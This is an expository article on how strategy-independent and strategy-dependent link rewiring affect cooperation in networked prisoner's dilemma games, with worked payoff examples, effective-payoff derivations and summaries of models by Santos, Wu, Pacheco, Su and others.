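# Strategy-independent and strategy-dependent link rewiring in networked prisoner's dilemma games: effects on cooperation

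## The prisoner's dilemma on a network and the ways links can change

In evolutionary game theory, a networked prisoner's dilemma is a model in which players occupy the nodes of a network, play a two-person game with each partner they are linked to, and sometimes copy the behaviour of a partner who earns more. Biologists, physicists and social scientists use it to study how cooperation can persist when cheating earns more. Early versions keep the network fixed. *Coevolutionary games* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2009) traces the idea of rewiring, in which links break and form during the game, to papers from 2001 and 2002. *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026), a review, reports that rewiring rules often promote cooperation under conditions where defection would otherwise dominate. However, some kinds of rewiring destroy cooperation, and a major factor is whether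 a link's chance of breaking depends on who cooperates.

### The game

Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Two cooperators each earn the reward R, and two defectors each earn the punishment P. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S. In the prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S, so defecting earns more whatever the partner does, but two defectors each earn less than they would if both cooperated.

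Classical game theory assumes perfectly rational players and so predicts mutual defection. Evolutionary game theory drops that assumption because, as Szabó and Fáth explain in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, animals do not reason about strategy and people often rely on habit and rules of thumb. Players in its models instead follow simple rules for copying strategies. In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, defection spreads.

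Most papers reduce the four payoffs to one adjustable parameter. In the donation game, a cooperator pays c to give each partner a benefit b, with b > c, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, and only the ratio b/c matters. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, R = 1, P = S = 0, and only T varies, usually between 1 and 2. The weak game is slightly more favorable to cooperators because a cooperator who meets a defector earns as much as another defector would. A value of T from one study therefore does not convert directly into a value of b/c from another.

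A player's payoff is summed over its links. In the donation game, a cooperator with k partners, i of whom cooperate, earns bi − ck, and a defector with j cooperating partners earns bj. In an example with b = 4 and c = 1, six players form two triangles (1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6), and one link joins player 3 to player 4. Players 4, 5 and 6 defect throughout.

| Player | Partners | Payoff while 1, 2 and 3 cooperate | Payoff once player 1 defects |
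|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4, 5 | 0 | 0 |

While their triangle is intact, the cooperators earn 17 in total and the defectors earn 4. Even player 3, who provides a benefit to a defector, earns more than that defector. When player 1 defects, it gains 2 and leaves players 2 and 3 with almost nothing. If they copy player 1, all three drop to zero. A defector among cooperators therefore earns more than its neighbours, but a group of cooperators earns more than a group of defectors. The network determines which of these comparisons players can make, and so affects whether cooperation survives.

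### Three ways to copy

Under proportional imitation, a player who earns less than a randomly drawn partner copies that partner with probability

(partner's payoff − own payoff) / ((T − S) × the larger of the two degrees),

where a player's degree is its number of links. The denominator is the widest gap the two payoffs could show, which keeps the probability at or below 1. Once player 1 in the table defects, player 2 copies with probability (8 − 2)/(5 × 2) = 0.6. Nobody ever copies a partner who earns less.

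The Fermi rule, which takes its name from a function in statistical physics, does allow such mistakes. The copying probability is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (partner's payoff − own payoff))),

where β is the selection strength. At β = 0 copying is a coin flip; at very large β the higher earner always wins. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, mostly set β at 0.005, and with that value player 2's shortfall of 6 points gives a copying probability of about 0.51. With β = 1 it would be above 0.99.

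The choice between these two rules matters when players differ in their number of links. Well-connected players accumulate larger payoffs and larger payoff gaps, so under the Fermi rule a single β means stronger selection for them than for players with few links. For that reason Szolnoki and Perc (2009), in *Emergence of multilevel selection in the prisoner's dilemma game*, chose proportional imitation for networks with unequal degrees. They also cautioned that the effect they found may weaken if copying is nearly random. Santos and colleagues used the Fermi rule even though their rewiring makes degrees very unequal.

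In death-birth updating, a randomly chosen player gives up its strategy and takes one from a partner. The chance of copying partner j is

F_j / (sum of F over all partners), with F = 1 + δ × payoff,

where δ is again a selection strength, normally tiny. The player's own payoff plays no part. Suppose player 3 updates while the first triangle still cooperates, with δ = 0.01. Its partners 1, 2 and 4 have weights 1.06, 1.06 and 1.04, so it ends up cooperating with probability 0.671, against 0.667 if payoffs did not count at all. Theorists call this regime weak selection: each nudge is minute, and the mathematics tracks how the nudges add up until one strategy takes over the whole population, an event called fixation.

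### What a fixed network can do

The benchmark for everything that follows comes from Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. On a fixed network with death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > k,

where k is the average degree. "Favours" has an exact meaning here. A strategy with no effect on payoffs, starting from one player in a population of N, takes over with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if a lone cooperator does better than that.

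The rule follows from comparing the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector that are both partners of a player about to copy one of them. The cooperator pays c on each of its k links, so it can earn more than the defector only if more of its k − 1 other partners cooperate than the defector's do. Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation, which tracks how often each kind of linked pair occurs instead of the whole network, and found that under weak selection the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating partner than the defector. Its advantage is therefore b − ck, which is positive when b/c exceeds k.

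The network contributes only that one extra partner. Strategies spread along links, so neighbours often hold copies of the same earlier player's strategy, and cooperators end up beside cooperators more often than they would by chance, an excess called assortment. Assortment brings a cooperator one extra b however many links it has, but the cooperator gives up c on every link, so sparse networks help cooperation and dense ones do not.

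Simulations largely support the rule that cooperation is favoured when b/c > k. Ohtsuki and colleagues ran a million trials per setting on populations of 100 and 500, with average degrees from 2 to 10, and concluded that the condition is necessary but not quite sufficient. The fit was better in the larger population and somewhat worse on scale-free networks, where a few hubs hold very many links. Their derivation assumes weak selection and a population much larger than k, and the result depends on the updating rule. If the updating player may keep its own strategy, which competes on equal terms with its partners' strategies, the threshold rises to k + 2. If players instead reproduce in proportion to payoff and then replace a random neighbour (birth-death updating), cooperation is never favoured, because the competing cooperator and defector are neighbours and the defector receives from the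 cooperator the benefit b that it would otherwise lack.

Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, extended the result to networks whose links differ in strength, provided each player's link strengths add up to the same total. They replaced k with an "effective degree". According to *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, the critical ratio on large uneven networks stays near the average degree if all players update their strategies equally often, and falls below it if better-connected players update less often.

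The rule suggests that cooperation would be hard to sustain in human societies. Santos and colleagues collected measured networks with average degrees from 2 to 170, including 4 for co-authorship among mathematicians, 15 for co-authorship among biologists, and 30 for film actors. Taken at face value, the rule would require benefits thirty times the cost for film actors to cooperate. Santos and colleagues addressed this problem by allowing links to change.

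### What a rewiring rule has to settle

A rewiring rule specifies which link to move, which of its two players keeps it, and whom that player is linked to next. These choices can depend on the strategies of the two players, on payoffs, on whether a player has just copied another's strategy, or on none of these.

Exogenous link change does not depend on anything that happens in the game. In one version of the model in Antonioni and Tomassini (2011), *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games*, the computer picks two links at random, at a fixed rate, and swaps their ends, so every player keeps the same number of partners. In the model of Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023), *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks*, the whole population switches between predefined networks, with probabilities that depend only on the current network.

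An adoption-triggered rule applies whenever a player copies a new strategy, whichever strategy it is. In *Resolving social dilemmas on evolving random networks* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2009), that player loses every link except the one to the player it copied, and all players gain random new links at long or short intervals.

Under a strategy-dependent rule, the strategies of two linked players affect what happens to their link. *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2010) gives a simple example. The simulation picks a random link and breaks it with a probability that depends on its type, C-C, C-D or D-D. If the link breaks, one of the two players, chosen with equal probability, links to a random player they weren't already linked to. Strategy affects only whether the link breaks.

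Under payoff-dependent rules, links change according to players' payoffs. Perc and Szolnoki describe an early rule by Ebel and Bornholdt, in which a player tries out a random new partner and, if the player's average payoff rises, keeps the new partner and drops the one it scores worst against. Many rules combine types. In the model of Santos and colleagues, for example, a player wants to leave a partner who defects, but the two players' payoffs determine who gets to redirect the link.

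These differences affect how much we learn from a finding that rewiring promotes cooperation. Su and colleagues call it unsurprising that cooperation spreads when cooperators can find one another and drop defectors. Perc and Szolnoki made the same objection years earlier, adding that modellers should assume defectors are as skilful at choosing partners as cooperators are. A strategy-independent rule avoids the objection because it gives neither side a special ability. If cooperation increases under such a rule, a less obvious mechanism must be producing the assortment.

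### One label, two kinds of rule

"Strategy-independent" has two meanings in this literature. Szolnoki and Perc call their adoption-triggered rule "fully strategy independent" because, as written, it treats C-C, C-D and D-D links the same. Antonioni and Tomassini's random swaps also treat these links the same, but the two rules have opposite effects in the prisoner's dilemma. Random swapping cut the average level of cooperation from 0.131 on a fixed network to 0.055 with one swap for every ten strategy updates, while the adoption-triggered rule strongly promotes cooperation when new links are rare.

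A player can adopt a new strategy only from a partner who plays differently, so this rule cuts links only where cooperators and defectors meet. The copier keeps only its link to the partner it copied, who now plays the same strategy. The rule does not depend on anyone's strategy, but each adoption leaves a pair who play alike and separates the copier from neighbours who play its old strategy. Random swaps can occur anywhere, including inside a cooperative cluster, and they tend to dilute any assortment that copying has built up.

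Kun and Scheuring's model in *Evolution of cooperation on dynamical graphs* falls between strategy-independent and strategy-dependent rewiring, though Perc and Szolnoki list it as strategy-independent alongside their own. Relinking follows every death-birth update, so its timing is not strictly exogenous, but it happens whether or not the strategy changed. The links to be replaced are chosen at random, and the link to the player just copied is not protected. The effect resembles that of random noise. When a tenth of the updated player's links change each time, the threshold for cooperation rises from roughly b/c > k to roughly b/c > 1.5k. The helpful rule therefore differs from the harmful ones less in being triggered by copying than in keeping the link to the copied player.

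Su and colleagues found that strictly exogenous switching between certain networks made of dense and sparse communities can favour cooperation, even when each network would suppress it if left unchanged.

### How fast links move

Because links and strategies change side by side, every rewiring model must also specify how often each is updated. Santos and colleagues use a timescale ratio W: each event is a strategy update with probability 1/(1 + W) and a link update otherwise. W = 0 means a fixed network, and W = 4 means an average of four link updates for each strategy update. Their population of 1,000 players with 30 links each has 15,000 links, so even at W = 4 a given link is considered for rewiring only about once every four rounds, where a round is an average of one strategy update per player.

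Other papers measure the speed of link changes in different units. Wu and colleagues set the probability that a time step updates strategies instead of links, which converts directly into W. Su and colleagues count how many times the average player updates before the entire network switches. A value of 1 therefore replaces the whole network about once a round, a much larger change than one link event in the other models. Szolnoki and Perc set only τ, the number of rounds between additions of new links. Deletion has no separate rate in their model because links are deleted when players copy strategies, so it nearly stops once copying stalls.

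When link changes become rare, the models of Santos, Wu, Su and their colleagues all approach a fixed network. The model of Szolnoki and Perc does not, because a large τ slows only the addition of links. Copying still removes them, so the network breaks up into nearly isolated groups. When link changes are very fast, the outcome depends on the rewiring rule. Kun and Scheuring note that very fast random relinking turns the network into a well-mixed population, where defection wins. In the model of Santos and colleagues, where players try to leave defectors, faster rewiring instead favors cooperation, and cooperators take over above a critical value of W.

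## What very fast rewiring does to the game

When links change much faster than strategies, the network has time between copying events to settle into a steady mixture of C-C, C-D and D-D links. That mixture determines what cooperators and defectors earn on average, so a short calculation predicts which strategy wins. Wu and colleagues did this calculation for their link-breaking rule and found that fast rewiring turns the networked dilemma into an ordinary game in a well-mixed population, but with altered payoffs. Cooperation can survive only if the altered payoffs no longer form a prisoner's dilemma.

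### How a single link changes

In this model, N players have an average of L links each, with L much smaller than N. At each time step, a strategy is updated with probability w. Otherwise, a random link is chosen, and it breaks with probability k_CC, k_CD or k_DD, depending on its type. (These are unrelated to the degree k in the rule b/c > k.) When a link breaks, a coin flip decides which of its two players keeps it and connects to a random new partner, so the total number of links never changes. All three probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so some C-C links break and some C-D links last.

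Let x be the share of cooperators, which barely moves while the links are changing. A broken C-C link always leaves a cooperator at one end, so it can become a C-D link but cannot turn into a D-D link in one move. Four changes are possible:

| Change | Probability, once the simulation picks the link |
|---|---|
| C-C to C-D | k_CC × (1 − x) |
| C-D to C-C | k_CD × x/2 |
| C-D to D-D | k_CD × (1 − x)/2 |
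| D-D to C-D | k_DD × x |

The halves in the middle rows come from the coin flip. A C-D link becomes a C-C link only if it breaks, the cooperator keeps it, and the new partner also cooperates.

The mixture stops shifting when as many links turn from C-C into C-D as turn back, and likewise for D-D. Writing p for the share of each type, this requires

p_CC × k_CC(1 − x) = p_CD × k_CD x/2, and

p_DD × k_DD x = p_CD × k_CD(1 − x)/2.

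The solution is that p_CC, p_CD and p_DD are proportional to

x²/k_CC, 2x(1 − x)/k_CD and (1 − x)²/k_DD.

The numerators are the shares that random pairing would produce. The factor 1/k is the average number of times the simulation picks a link before it breaks, a measure of the link's lifetime. Types of link that last longer are therefore more common than they would be under random pairing. The calculation leaves out double links between the same two players, which are rare when L is much smaller than N.

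### The effective payoff matrix

Each C-C link has two cooperators at its ends and each C-D link has one. Dividing the ends among the players shows that a cooperator's numbers of cooperating and defecting partners are proportional to x/k_CC and (1 − x)/k_CD. For a defector, the numbers are proportional to x/k_CD and (1 − x)/k_DD, with the same constant. Average payoffs are then proportional to

R x/k_CC + S(1 − x)/k_CD for a cooperator, and

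T x/k_CD + P(1 − x)/k_DD for a defector.

These are the payoffs of a well-mixed population that plays the following game:

| | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|
| C earns | R/k_CC | S/k_CD |
| D earns | T/k_CD | P/k_DD |

Fast rewiring thus multiplies each payoff by the lifetime of the link that yields it. Exploiting a cooperator still yields a higher payoff per encounter than cooperating with one, but an exploitative link that soon breaks may yield less in total than a cooperative link that lasts.

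### When all links are equally fragile

If k_CC = k_CD = k_DD, every entry in the matrix shrinks or grows by the same factor, and the game is the original dilemma again. The link shares are x², 2x(1 − x) and (1 − x)², as in random pairing. A defector's lead over a cooperator is proportional to

x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S),

which is positive for every x, because T > R and P > S. Defection therefore spreads from any starting point. This proves that very fast strategy-independent rewiring restores the well-mixed result, even on a sparse network where b/c > k would favour cooperation if the links stayed put. Copying still places cooperators beside cooperators, but the links move on before that assortment can affect anyone's payoff.

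The proof requires new partners to come at random from the whole population. The random link swaps of Antonioni and Tomassini gradually push a network towards that condition, although each player keeps the same number of links. Switching among a few fixed networks, as in the model of Su and colleagues, does not meet the condition. *Deterministic theory of evolutionary games on temporal networks* (2024) gives a related result for activity-driven networks, in which players become active now and then and form short-lived links. Under weak selection, these networks add no clustering effect to the payoffs, only a term for spite, meaning that one strategy's gain in local competition is the other's loss.

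### When links to defectors break sooner

Full cooperation is stable if a lone defector among cooperators earns less than they do. In the effective game, that means R/k_CC > T/k_CD, or

k_CD/k_CC > T/R.

A slight bias against C-D links is therefore not enough. If T/R = 1.5, C-D links must be more than 1.5 times as likely to break as C-C links.

Full defection usually remains stable as well, because a lone cooperator earns less than the defectors around it whenever P/k_DD > S/k_CD. The dilemma has then become a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what most others do. The winner depends on whether the initial share of cooperators exceeds

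x* = (P/k_DD − S/k_CD) / [(R/k_CC − T/k_CD) + (P/k_DD − S/k_CD)].

Take R = 1, S = 0, T = 1.5 and P = 0.5, with k_CC = 0.2, k_CD = 0.6 and k_DD = 0.5. The effective payoffs are 5 for mutual cooperation, 0 for the exploited cooperator, 2.5 for the defector who exploits it and 1 for mutual defection. Cooperating is now the better reply to a cooperator, since 5 exceeds 2.5, and x* = 1/(2.5 + 1) = 2/7. With an average of four links per player, the two strategies compare as follows:

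| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's partners | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's partners | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 C, 3.0 D | 1.0 | 0.3 C, 3.7 D | 2.3 |
| 2/7 (about 29%) | 2.7 C, 2.3 D | 2.7 | 0.9 C, 2.7 D | 2.7 |
| 50% | 3.9 C, 1.3 D | 3.9 | 1.3 C, 1.5 D | 2.7 |

Cooperators gain in two ways. A larger fraction of their partners cooperate, and they have more partners in total, 5.2 against 2.8 when the population is evenly split. Neither advantage helps when cooperators are very rare. When they make up 10% of the population, three quarters of a cooperator's partners defect, and a lone cooperator meets only defectors. But on a slowly changing network, a lone cooperator has a cooperating partner as soon as a neighbour copies it.

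Because links themselves have value here, the zero point of the payoffs matters. The example uses a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5, plus a bonus of 0.5 for every encounter. On a fixed network where everyone has the same degree, this bonus has no effect. Under fast rewiring it favours cooperators, who have more links. Without the bonus, R = 0.5 and T = 1, so C-D links must be more than twice as fragile as C-C links, and with the same breaking probabilities the threshold rises from 2/7 to 1/2. Two models with the same b/c can therefore require different amounts of selective rewiring for cooperation.

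### Why fragile D-D links also help

The probability k_DD affects x*, although it does not appear in the condition k_CD/k_CC > T/R. In the example, x* falls from 2/3 when k_DD = 0.1 to 2/7 when k_DD = 0.5 and 2/11 when k_DD = 0.9, so fewer initial cooperators are needed when defectors abandon one another quickly.

Breaking D-D links faster helps cooperators. Wu and colleagues call this counterintuitive, because a defector freed from another defector can look for a cooperator to exploit. Defectors do find more cooperators that way, but the total number of links is constant, so breaking D-D links faster raises the numbers of C-C and C-D links in the same proportion. Everyone's payoff from cooperators grows by the same factor, while defectors lose part of their payoff from one another. That payoff, P per D-D link, was what made a population of defectors hard to invade. If P = 0, as in the plain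 donation game, D-D links yield nothing and x* does not depend on k_DD.

### Where the simulations depart from the theory

Wu and colleagues tested the theory with simulations of 100 players who started with four links each. In most runs, half the players cooperated at first and w was 0.01, which makes 99 link updates for each strategy update. Each of the 200 links was selected about 50 times per round. With strong selection (β = 10), there was almost no cooperation where k_CD/k_CC was below T/R, and cooperation was possible where it was above, as predicted. The region that supported cooperation shrank as T rose.

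With weak selection, the simulations produced far more cooperation than the theory predicted. Just beyond the predicted boundary, for k_CC between 0 and 0.6, nearly everyone ended up cooperating. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the small population, in which chance matters more, and to their use of population-wide shares instead of the shares in each player's neighbourhood.

But chance alone would not favour cooperators so consistently, and the copying rule suggests another cause. A random player compares itself with one of its partners, so players with more partners are picked for comparison more often. On average, defectors consider copying cooperators more often than the reverse, by a factor equal to the cooperators' average degree divided by the defectors'. In the evenly split example above, that factor is 5.2/2.8, or about 1.9. When payoffs hardly affect copying, this bias alone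 can spread cooperation. In an evenly split population, cooperators have more links whenever k_CC is below k_DD. Wu and colleagues set k_DD to 0.7 in these runs, so this was true wherever the surplus appeared.

Slower rewiring also makes the results depart from the theory. In runs with T = 1.9, the results fitted the theory when w was small but diverged from it as w grew, because the links no longer had time to reach their long-run mixture between copying events.

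### When the number of links can vary

An earlier model, called active linking, reached a similar effective game without fixing the number of links. In it, Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, let two unconnected players i and j form a link at rate α_i α_j, where α measures a player's eagerness for new partners. An existing link dissolves at rate γ_ij, which depends on the two strategies. Once formation balances loss, the fraction of possible links of each type that exist at any moment is

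φ_ij = α_i α_j / (α_i α_j + γ_ij).

Each effective payoff is the original payoff times φ, which replaces 1/k. For the donation game, Pacheco and colleagues define r = (φ_CC − φ_CD)/φ_CC and find that full cooperation becomes stable when r > c/b. This is equivalent to the earlier condition, φ_CC/φ_CD > T/R. They point out that r > c/b has the same form as Hamilton's rule, the biological condition for helping relatives, where r is relatedness.

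The main example from Pacheco and colleagues uses b = 1, c = 0.5 and α = 0.4 for both strategies, with C-C, C-D and D-D links dissolving at rates 0.1, 0.8 and 0.32. The formula gives a threshold of about 37% cooperators, close to the 35% they quote. When half of 100 players cooperate at the start, cooperation is almost certain to take over under fast linking, but has practically no chance on a complete network, where everyone is linked to everyone.

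Letting the number of links vary introduces a limit that the model of Wu and colleagues does not have. Since φ cannot exceed 1, players who are very eager to form links end up linked to almost everybody, whatever the dissolution rates, and the game moves back towards the original dilemma. Even in the example, where C-D links dissolve eight times as fast as C-C links, a possible C-C link is only 3.7 times as likely to exist as a possible C-D link.

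The same effect appears when link lifetimes depend on payoffs. Pacheco and colleagues considered links that last in proportion to the average profit of the two players, so that C-D links last half as long as C-C links and D-D links vanish at once. Their formula implies that cooperation is stable if b/c > 2 + θ, where θ is the lifetime of a C-C link multiplied by α². Greater eagerness for partners increases θ and therefore raises the b/c ratio needed for stable cooperation.

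In simulations, Pacheco and colleagues found that the fast-linking prediction remained accurate until links adjusted about ten times more slowly than strategies. When links adjusted about a hundred times more slowly, the results matched those for a network that never changes. The crossover point depended on the selection strength.

Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested active linking under conditions less favourable to cooperators, using sparser networks of 100 players with α = 0.15 and the same b, c and dissolution rates. Cooperation again required fast linking and enough initial cooperators, whether the network began complete or with an average of eight links per player. Making some players inherently more popular changed little. Cooperation was hard to achieve under birth-death updating, which never favours it on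 fixed networks, but possible under death-birth updating.

They also swapped two of the rates, so that C-C links became more fragile than D-D links. Cooperation survived, but over a smaller range of conditions, because C-C links still outlast C-D links by barely enough to satisfy r > c/b. The change to D-D links does not affect the effective matrix because P = 0. By the formula, the required share of initial cooperators rises from about 18% to about 71%.

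Their main test divided each player's payoff by its number of links, which removes the direct reward for having many partners. Cooperation also survived this change, though it was slightly harder to maintain. This result does not follow from the effective matrix. With averaged payoffs, a lone defector among cooperators earns T per link, however few links it has, while the cooperators earn R, so full cooperation is not stable in the fast-linking limit. The evidence for this case therefore comes from the simulations, which averaged ten runs per setting.

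### When players can cooperate by degrees

*Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026) gives each player a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, instead of a choice between full cooperation and full defection, and gives each link a strength. A player's level gradually moves towards those of its partners, and faster towards those of partners who earn more. A link's strength moves towards the average of its two players' levels, so when links adjust very fast, the strength is 1 between two full cooperators, 1/2 between a full cooperator and a full defector, and 0 between two full defectors.

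If players had to choose one extreme or the other, the effective matrix would give b − c for mutual cooperation and b/2 for exploiting a cooperator, so full cooperation would be stable when b > 2c. Russell and colleagues find a higher threshold, b = 3c. The difference comes from small departures. Suppose that everyone cooperates at level m except one player at level y, whose payoff per partner is

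(y + m)/2 × (bm − cy).

A player who raises y slightly above m gains (b − c)m/2 per unit of y from the stronger link but loses cm by contributing more. The net gain, m(b − 3c)/2, is positive only if b > 3c. With b = 2.5 and c = 1, a full defector among full cooperators earns 1.25 per partner, less than their 1.5, but a player at level 0.9 earns 1.52. Cooperation can therefore erode in small steps, as players profit by giving a little less than everyone else, even where a sudden switch to full defection would lower a player's payoff.

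For large populations, Russell and colleagues prove that without noise everyone ends at the same level of cooperation, which lies within the initial range. They also study a population that starts with only full cooperators and full defectors. If b is at least 3c and the cooperators' initial share lies between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c), average cooperation never falls. If the share lies strictly inside that range, the final level approaches 1 as selection becomes stronger. With b = 5c, the range runs from 25% to 75%. The lower bound equals the threshold x* that the effective matrix gives for players who must either cooperate fully or defect fully.

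Cooperation spreads somewhat in this model even when payoffs have no influence on copying (β = 0). If cooperators start with a share s, the common level is then √(s(1 + s)/2), so an even split ends at about 0.61 instead of 0.5. Cooperators have stronger links and therefore more influence on others, much as well-connected cooperators serve as role models more often in the simulations of Wu and colleagues.

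Random noise in the players' levels lets the population drift outside its initial range. In numerical solutions with b = 3c, levels settle around 0.8 at every selection strength tested, whereas on a complete network they cluster near zero. Below b = 3c, stronger selection lowers the typical level, roughly as 1/√(β(3c − b)). The proof that a steady distribution exists applies only when the variance of the noise exceeds 4, which is very large for levels between 0 and 1. The numerical solutions use a variance of 0.01, so the proof does not cover the cooperative steady state they show at realistic noise.

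## Networks that change regardless of behaviour

Very fast random rewiring leads to defection, but at slower speeds the outcome depends on which features of the network the changes preserve. Early simulations suggested that rewiring unrelated to players' behaviour could only reduce cooperation, because it breaks up the clusters in which cooperators survive. An important exception is switching between networks with dense and sparse communities, which Su and colleagues studied.

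### Random changes break up clusters

When players copy each other's strategies, those with the same strategy become more likely to be linked. Random link swaps weaken this pattern, which is why they lowered cooperation in Antonioni and Tomassini's simulations. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) extended their test to networks of 4,000 players with an average of eight links each. Across 100 runs per setting, cooperation fell further as rewiring became more frequent.

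Kun and Scheuring also measured how random relinking affects the chance that a lone cooperator takes over. Even limited relinking reduced this chance considerably, though the reduction was smallest on scale-free networks.

In these models, a player's new partner can come from anywhere, so rewiring breaks up whole neighbourhoods. But a network can also keep the same people together and change only how densely they are linked, as in the main example of Su and colleagues.

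### The threshold when networks switch

In Su and colleagues' model, everyone plays the donation game with their current partners in each time step, and one random player updates by the death-birth rule under weak selection. The network then either stays the same or switches to another on a predefined list, regardless of the players' strategies. Selection favours cooperation if a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators.

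Selection favours cooperation if, when a player is about to copy one of its partners, a cooperating partner earns more on average than a rival partner. The average covers every such trio of player, cooperator and rival. It weights each network by the time the population spends in it, and each updating player by its reproductive value, which is the chance that everyone would end up with copies of its strategy if payoffs had no influence. The player's reproductive value is taken from the next network, because the network may change straight after the update.

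The payoffs of the cooperator and its rival depend on which of their partners cooperate. To work this out, Su and colleagues trace copies backwards. Any two players' strategies eventually lead back to the same earlier player, and τ is the average number of rounds this takes. (It is unrelated to the link-addition interval, which has the same symbol.) Players with a small τ have probably played alike for a long time. The critical ratio is

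(b/c)* = ν / (μ_rival − μ_own).

ν is τ between the cooperator and its rival, multiplied by the rival's number of links. μ_rival is the sum of τ between the cooperator and each of the rival's partners, and μ_own is the same sum over the cooperator's own partners. All three are averaged over the trios, with the weights described above.

None of these quantities depends on payoffs, so linear equations give them exactly. The denominator measures how much more closely the cooperator is related, through copying, to its own partners than to its rival's. Any extra benefit comes from that difference, so if it is negative, no b/c is high enough. The numerator is large when the rival is only distantly related to the cooperator and so probably does not pay the cost of cooperating. On a single large network where everyone has k links, the ratio is about k, consistent with the rule b/c > k.

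### A star and a complete community that trade places

In the main example, the population consists of two communities joined by a single link. One is a star, where a central hub is linked to every other member and those members, the leaves, have no other partners. The other is complete, so everyone in it is linked to everyone else. When the network jumps, the two communities swap structures. The average number of rounds between jumps is t.

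On a fixed network with two equal communities and a large population, (b/c)* is about −N/2, so selection opposes cooperation at every b/c. A sufficiently large b/c can favour cooperation only when there are fewer than 17 players. Cooperation fails because a player's reproductive value on a fixed network is proportional to its number of links. With 40 players, the complete community has 381 of the 420 link ends and therefore 91% of the reproductive value, and this share approaches 100% as the population grows. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the complete community, where everyone interacts with everyone and defection wins.

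With switching, and still for large equal communities,

(b/c)* = (t³ + 10t² + 26t + 19) / (t² + 4t + 3),

which is always within a third of t + 6.

| Average rounds between jumps, t | (b/c)* |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 15.9 |
| 100 | 106 |

The threshold is 6.3 even when switching is extremely fast, because the population moves between two structures and never becomes well mixed. The threshold rises steadily as jumps become rarer. Once t is comparable to N, a different formula applies, and the threshold becomes negative when t exceeds about 1.37N. (Su and colleagues give the cut-off as (√2 + 1)N, or about 2.41N, which does not match their formula.) Unequal communities also raise the threshold. At t = 1, it is 8.6 for a 70:30 split and 21.7 for a 90:10 split.

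### Why cooperators gain more than they lose

A leaf can copy only the hub, so it takes the hub's strategy whenever it updates. In a population of 40 with b = 10, c = 1 and δ = 0.002, if the hub and 9 of the 19 leaves cooperate and we ignore the link between the communities, the next update in the star adds 0.47 cooperators on average. This is because half of the star's members are defectors who would copy the cooperating hub. In a complete community with 10 cooperators and 10 defectors, the next update removes about 0.01 cooperators on average. Defectors earn more there, but weak selection makes them only slightly more likely to be copied. Su and colleagues made a similar comparison with much stronger selection (δ = 0.1), and the average gain in the star still exceeded the average loss in the complete community.

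On a fixed network, this gain stops once the whole star cooperates. The complete community soon loses nearly all its cooperators, and the population stays divided until defection reaches the hub and spreads through the star. With switching, the star becomes a complete community, where the number of cooperators falls slowly. The other community becomes a star, where cooperation spreads quickly from a cooperating hub.

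This account assumes that the hub cooperates. A defecting hub would convert its leaves just as fast, so speed alone cannot favour cooperators. Their advantage appears once each community has become uniform, because cooperation then crosses the link between the communities more easily than defection does. When everyone in the complete community cooperates and everyone in the star defects, the complete community's member at the link earns 170 and the star's leaves earn nothing. If the star's hub then updates, it copies the cooperator with probability 6.6%. If the star cooperates and the complete community defects, the hub copies the defector with probability 5.0%, which is what chance alone would give.

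Defectors spread while a community is dense and contains both strategies. A lone cooperator is at a disadvantage for as long as its community stays complete, which fits the threshold rising by about 1 for each extra round between jumps. The star phase limits the spread of defectors by bringing the whole community to one strategy within a few rounds.

*Promoting collective intelligence* (2024) reports that, among changing networks with random, star-shaped and clustered structures, those made up of single stars without clusters favoured cooperation most.

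### Which kinds of switching help

Switching also lowers the threshold for cooperation when there are more than two communities. Su and colleagues studied networks of four stars and four complete communities whose hubs are all linked to one another. With 1,200 players, (b/c)* was 188.1 on the fixed network and 3.49 with switching at t = 1. The threshold also fell when the communities were random or scale-free networks, for example sparse communities of 30 players with an average degree of 4 beside dense ones of 40 players with an average degree of 30. It fell with three networks instead of two and, more weakly, when the networks differed in only a small fraction of their links. When cooperators did take over, switching made them do so sooner. Under birth-death updating, however, the star example still had a negative critical ratio, so switching did not make selection favour cooperation there.

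The result reversed when the networks had no communities. Switching between two random networks, or between two scale-free ones, made cooperation harder than on either network alone. Each switch gives every player a new set of partners drawn from the whole population, as in the earlier rewiring models.

Su and colleagues then varied how evenly the links were spread over time. They took networks of 100 players with an average degree of 20, divided the links at random between two networks, and switched between them about once a round. An equal division gave the lowest threshold, (b/c)*. Putting nearly all the links into one network roughly doubled it in all six classes of network they tried. Defectors can exploit cooperative partnerships formed in the sparse network once the dense one returns.

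Uneven timing had the opposite effect. In this version, the two networks had equal numbers of links and were in use for the same total time, but some stays were short and others long. At the extreme, a stay either ended almost at once or lasted two rounds on average. This typically lowered (b/c)* by 20%, because clusters had time to form during the long stays.

### Testing with records of real contacts

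Results from artificial networks like these don't show whether changes in real social contacts help or hurt cooperation. Two groups of researchers simulated the game on records of who met whom and reached opposite conclusions.

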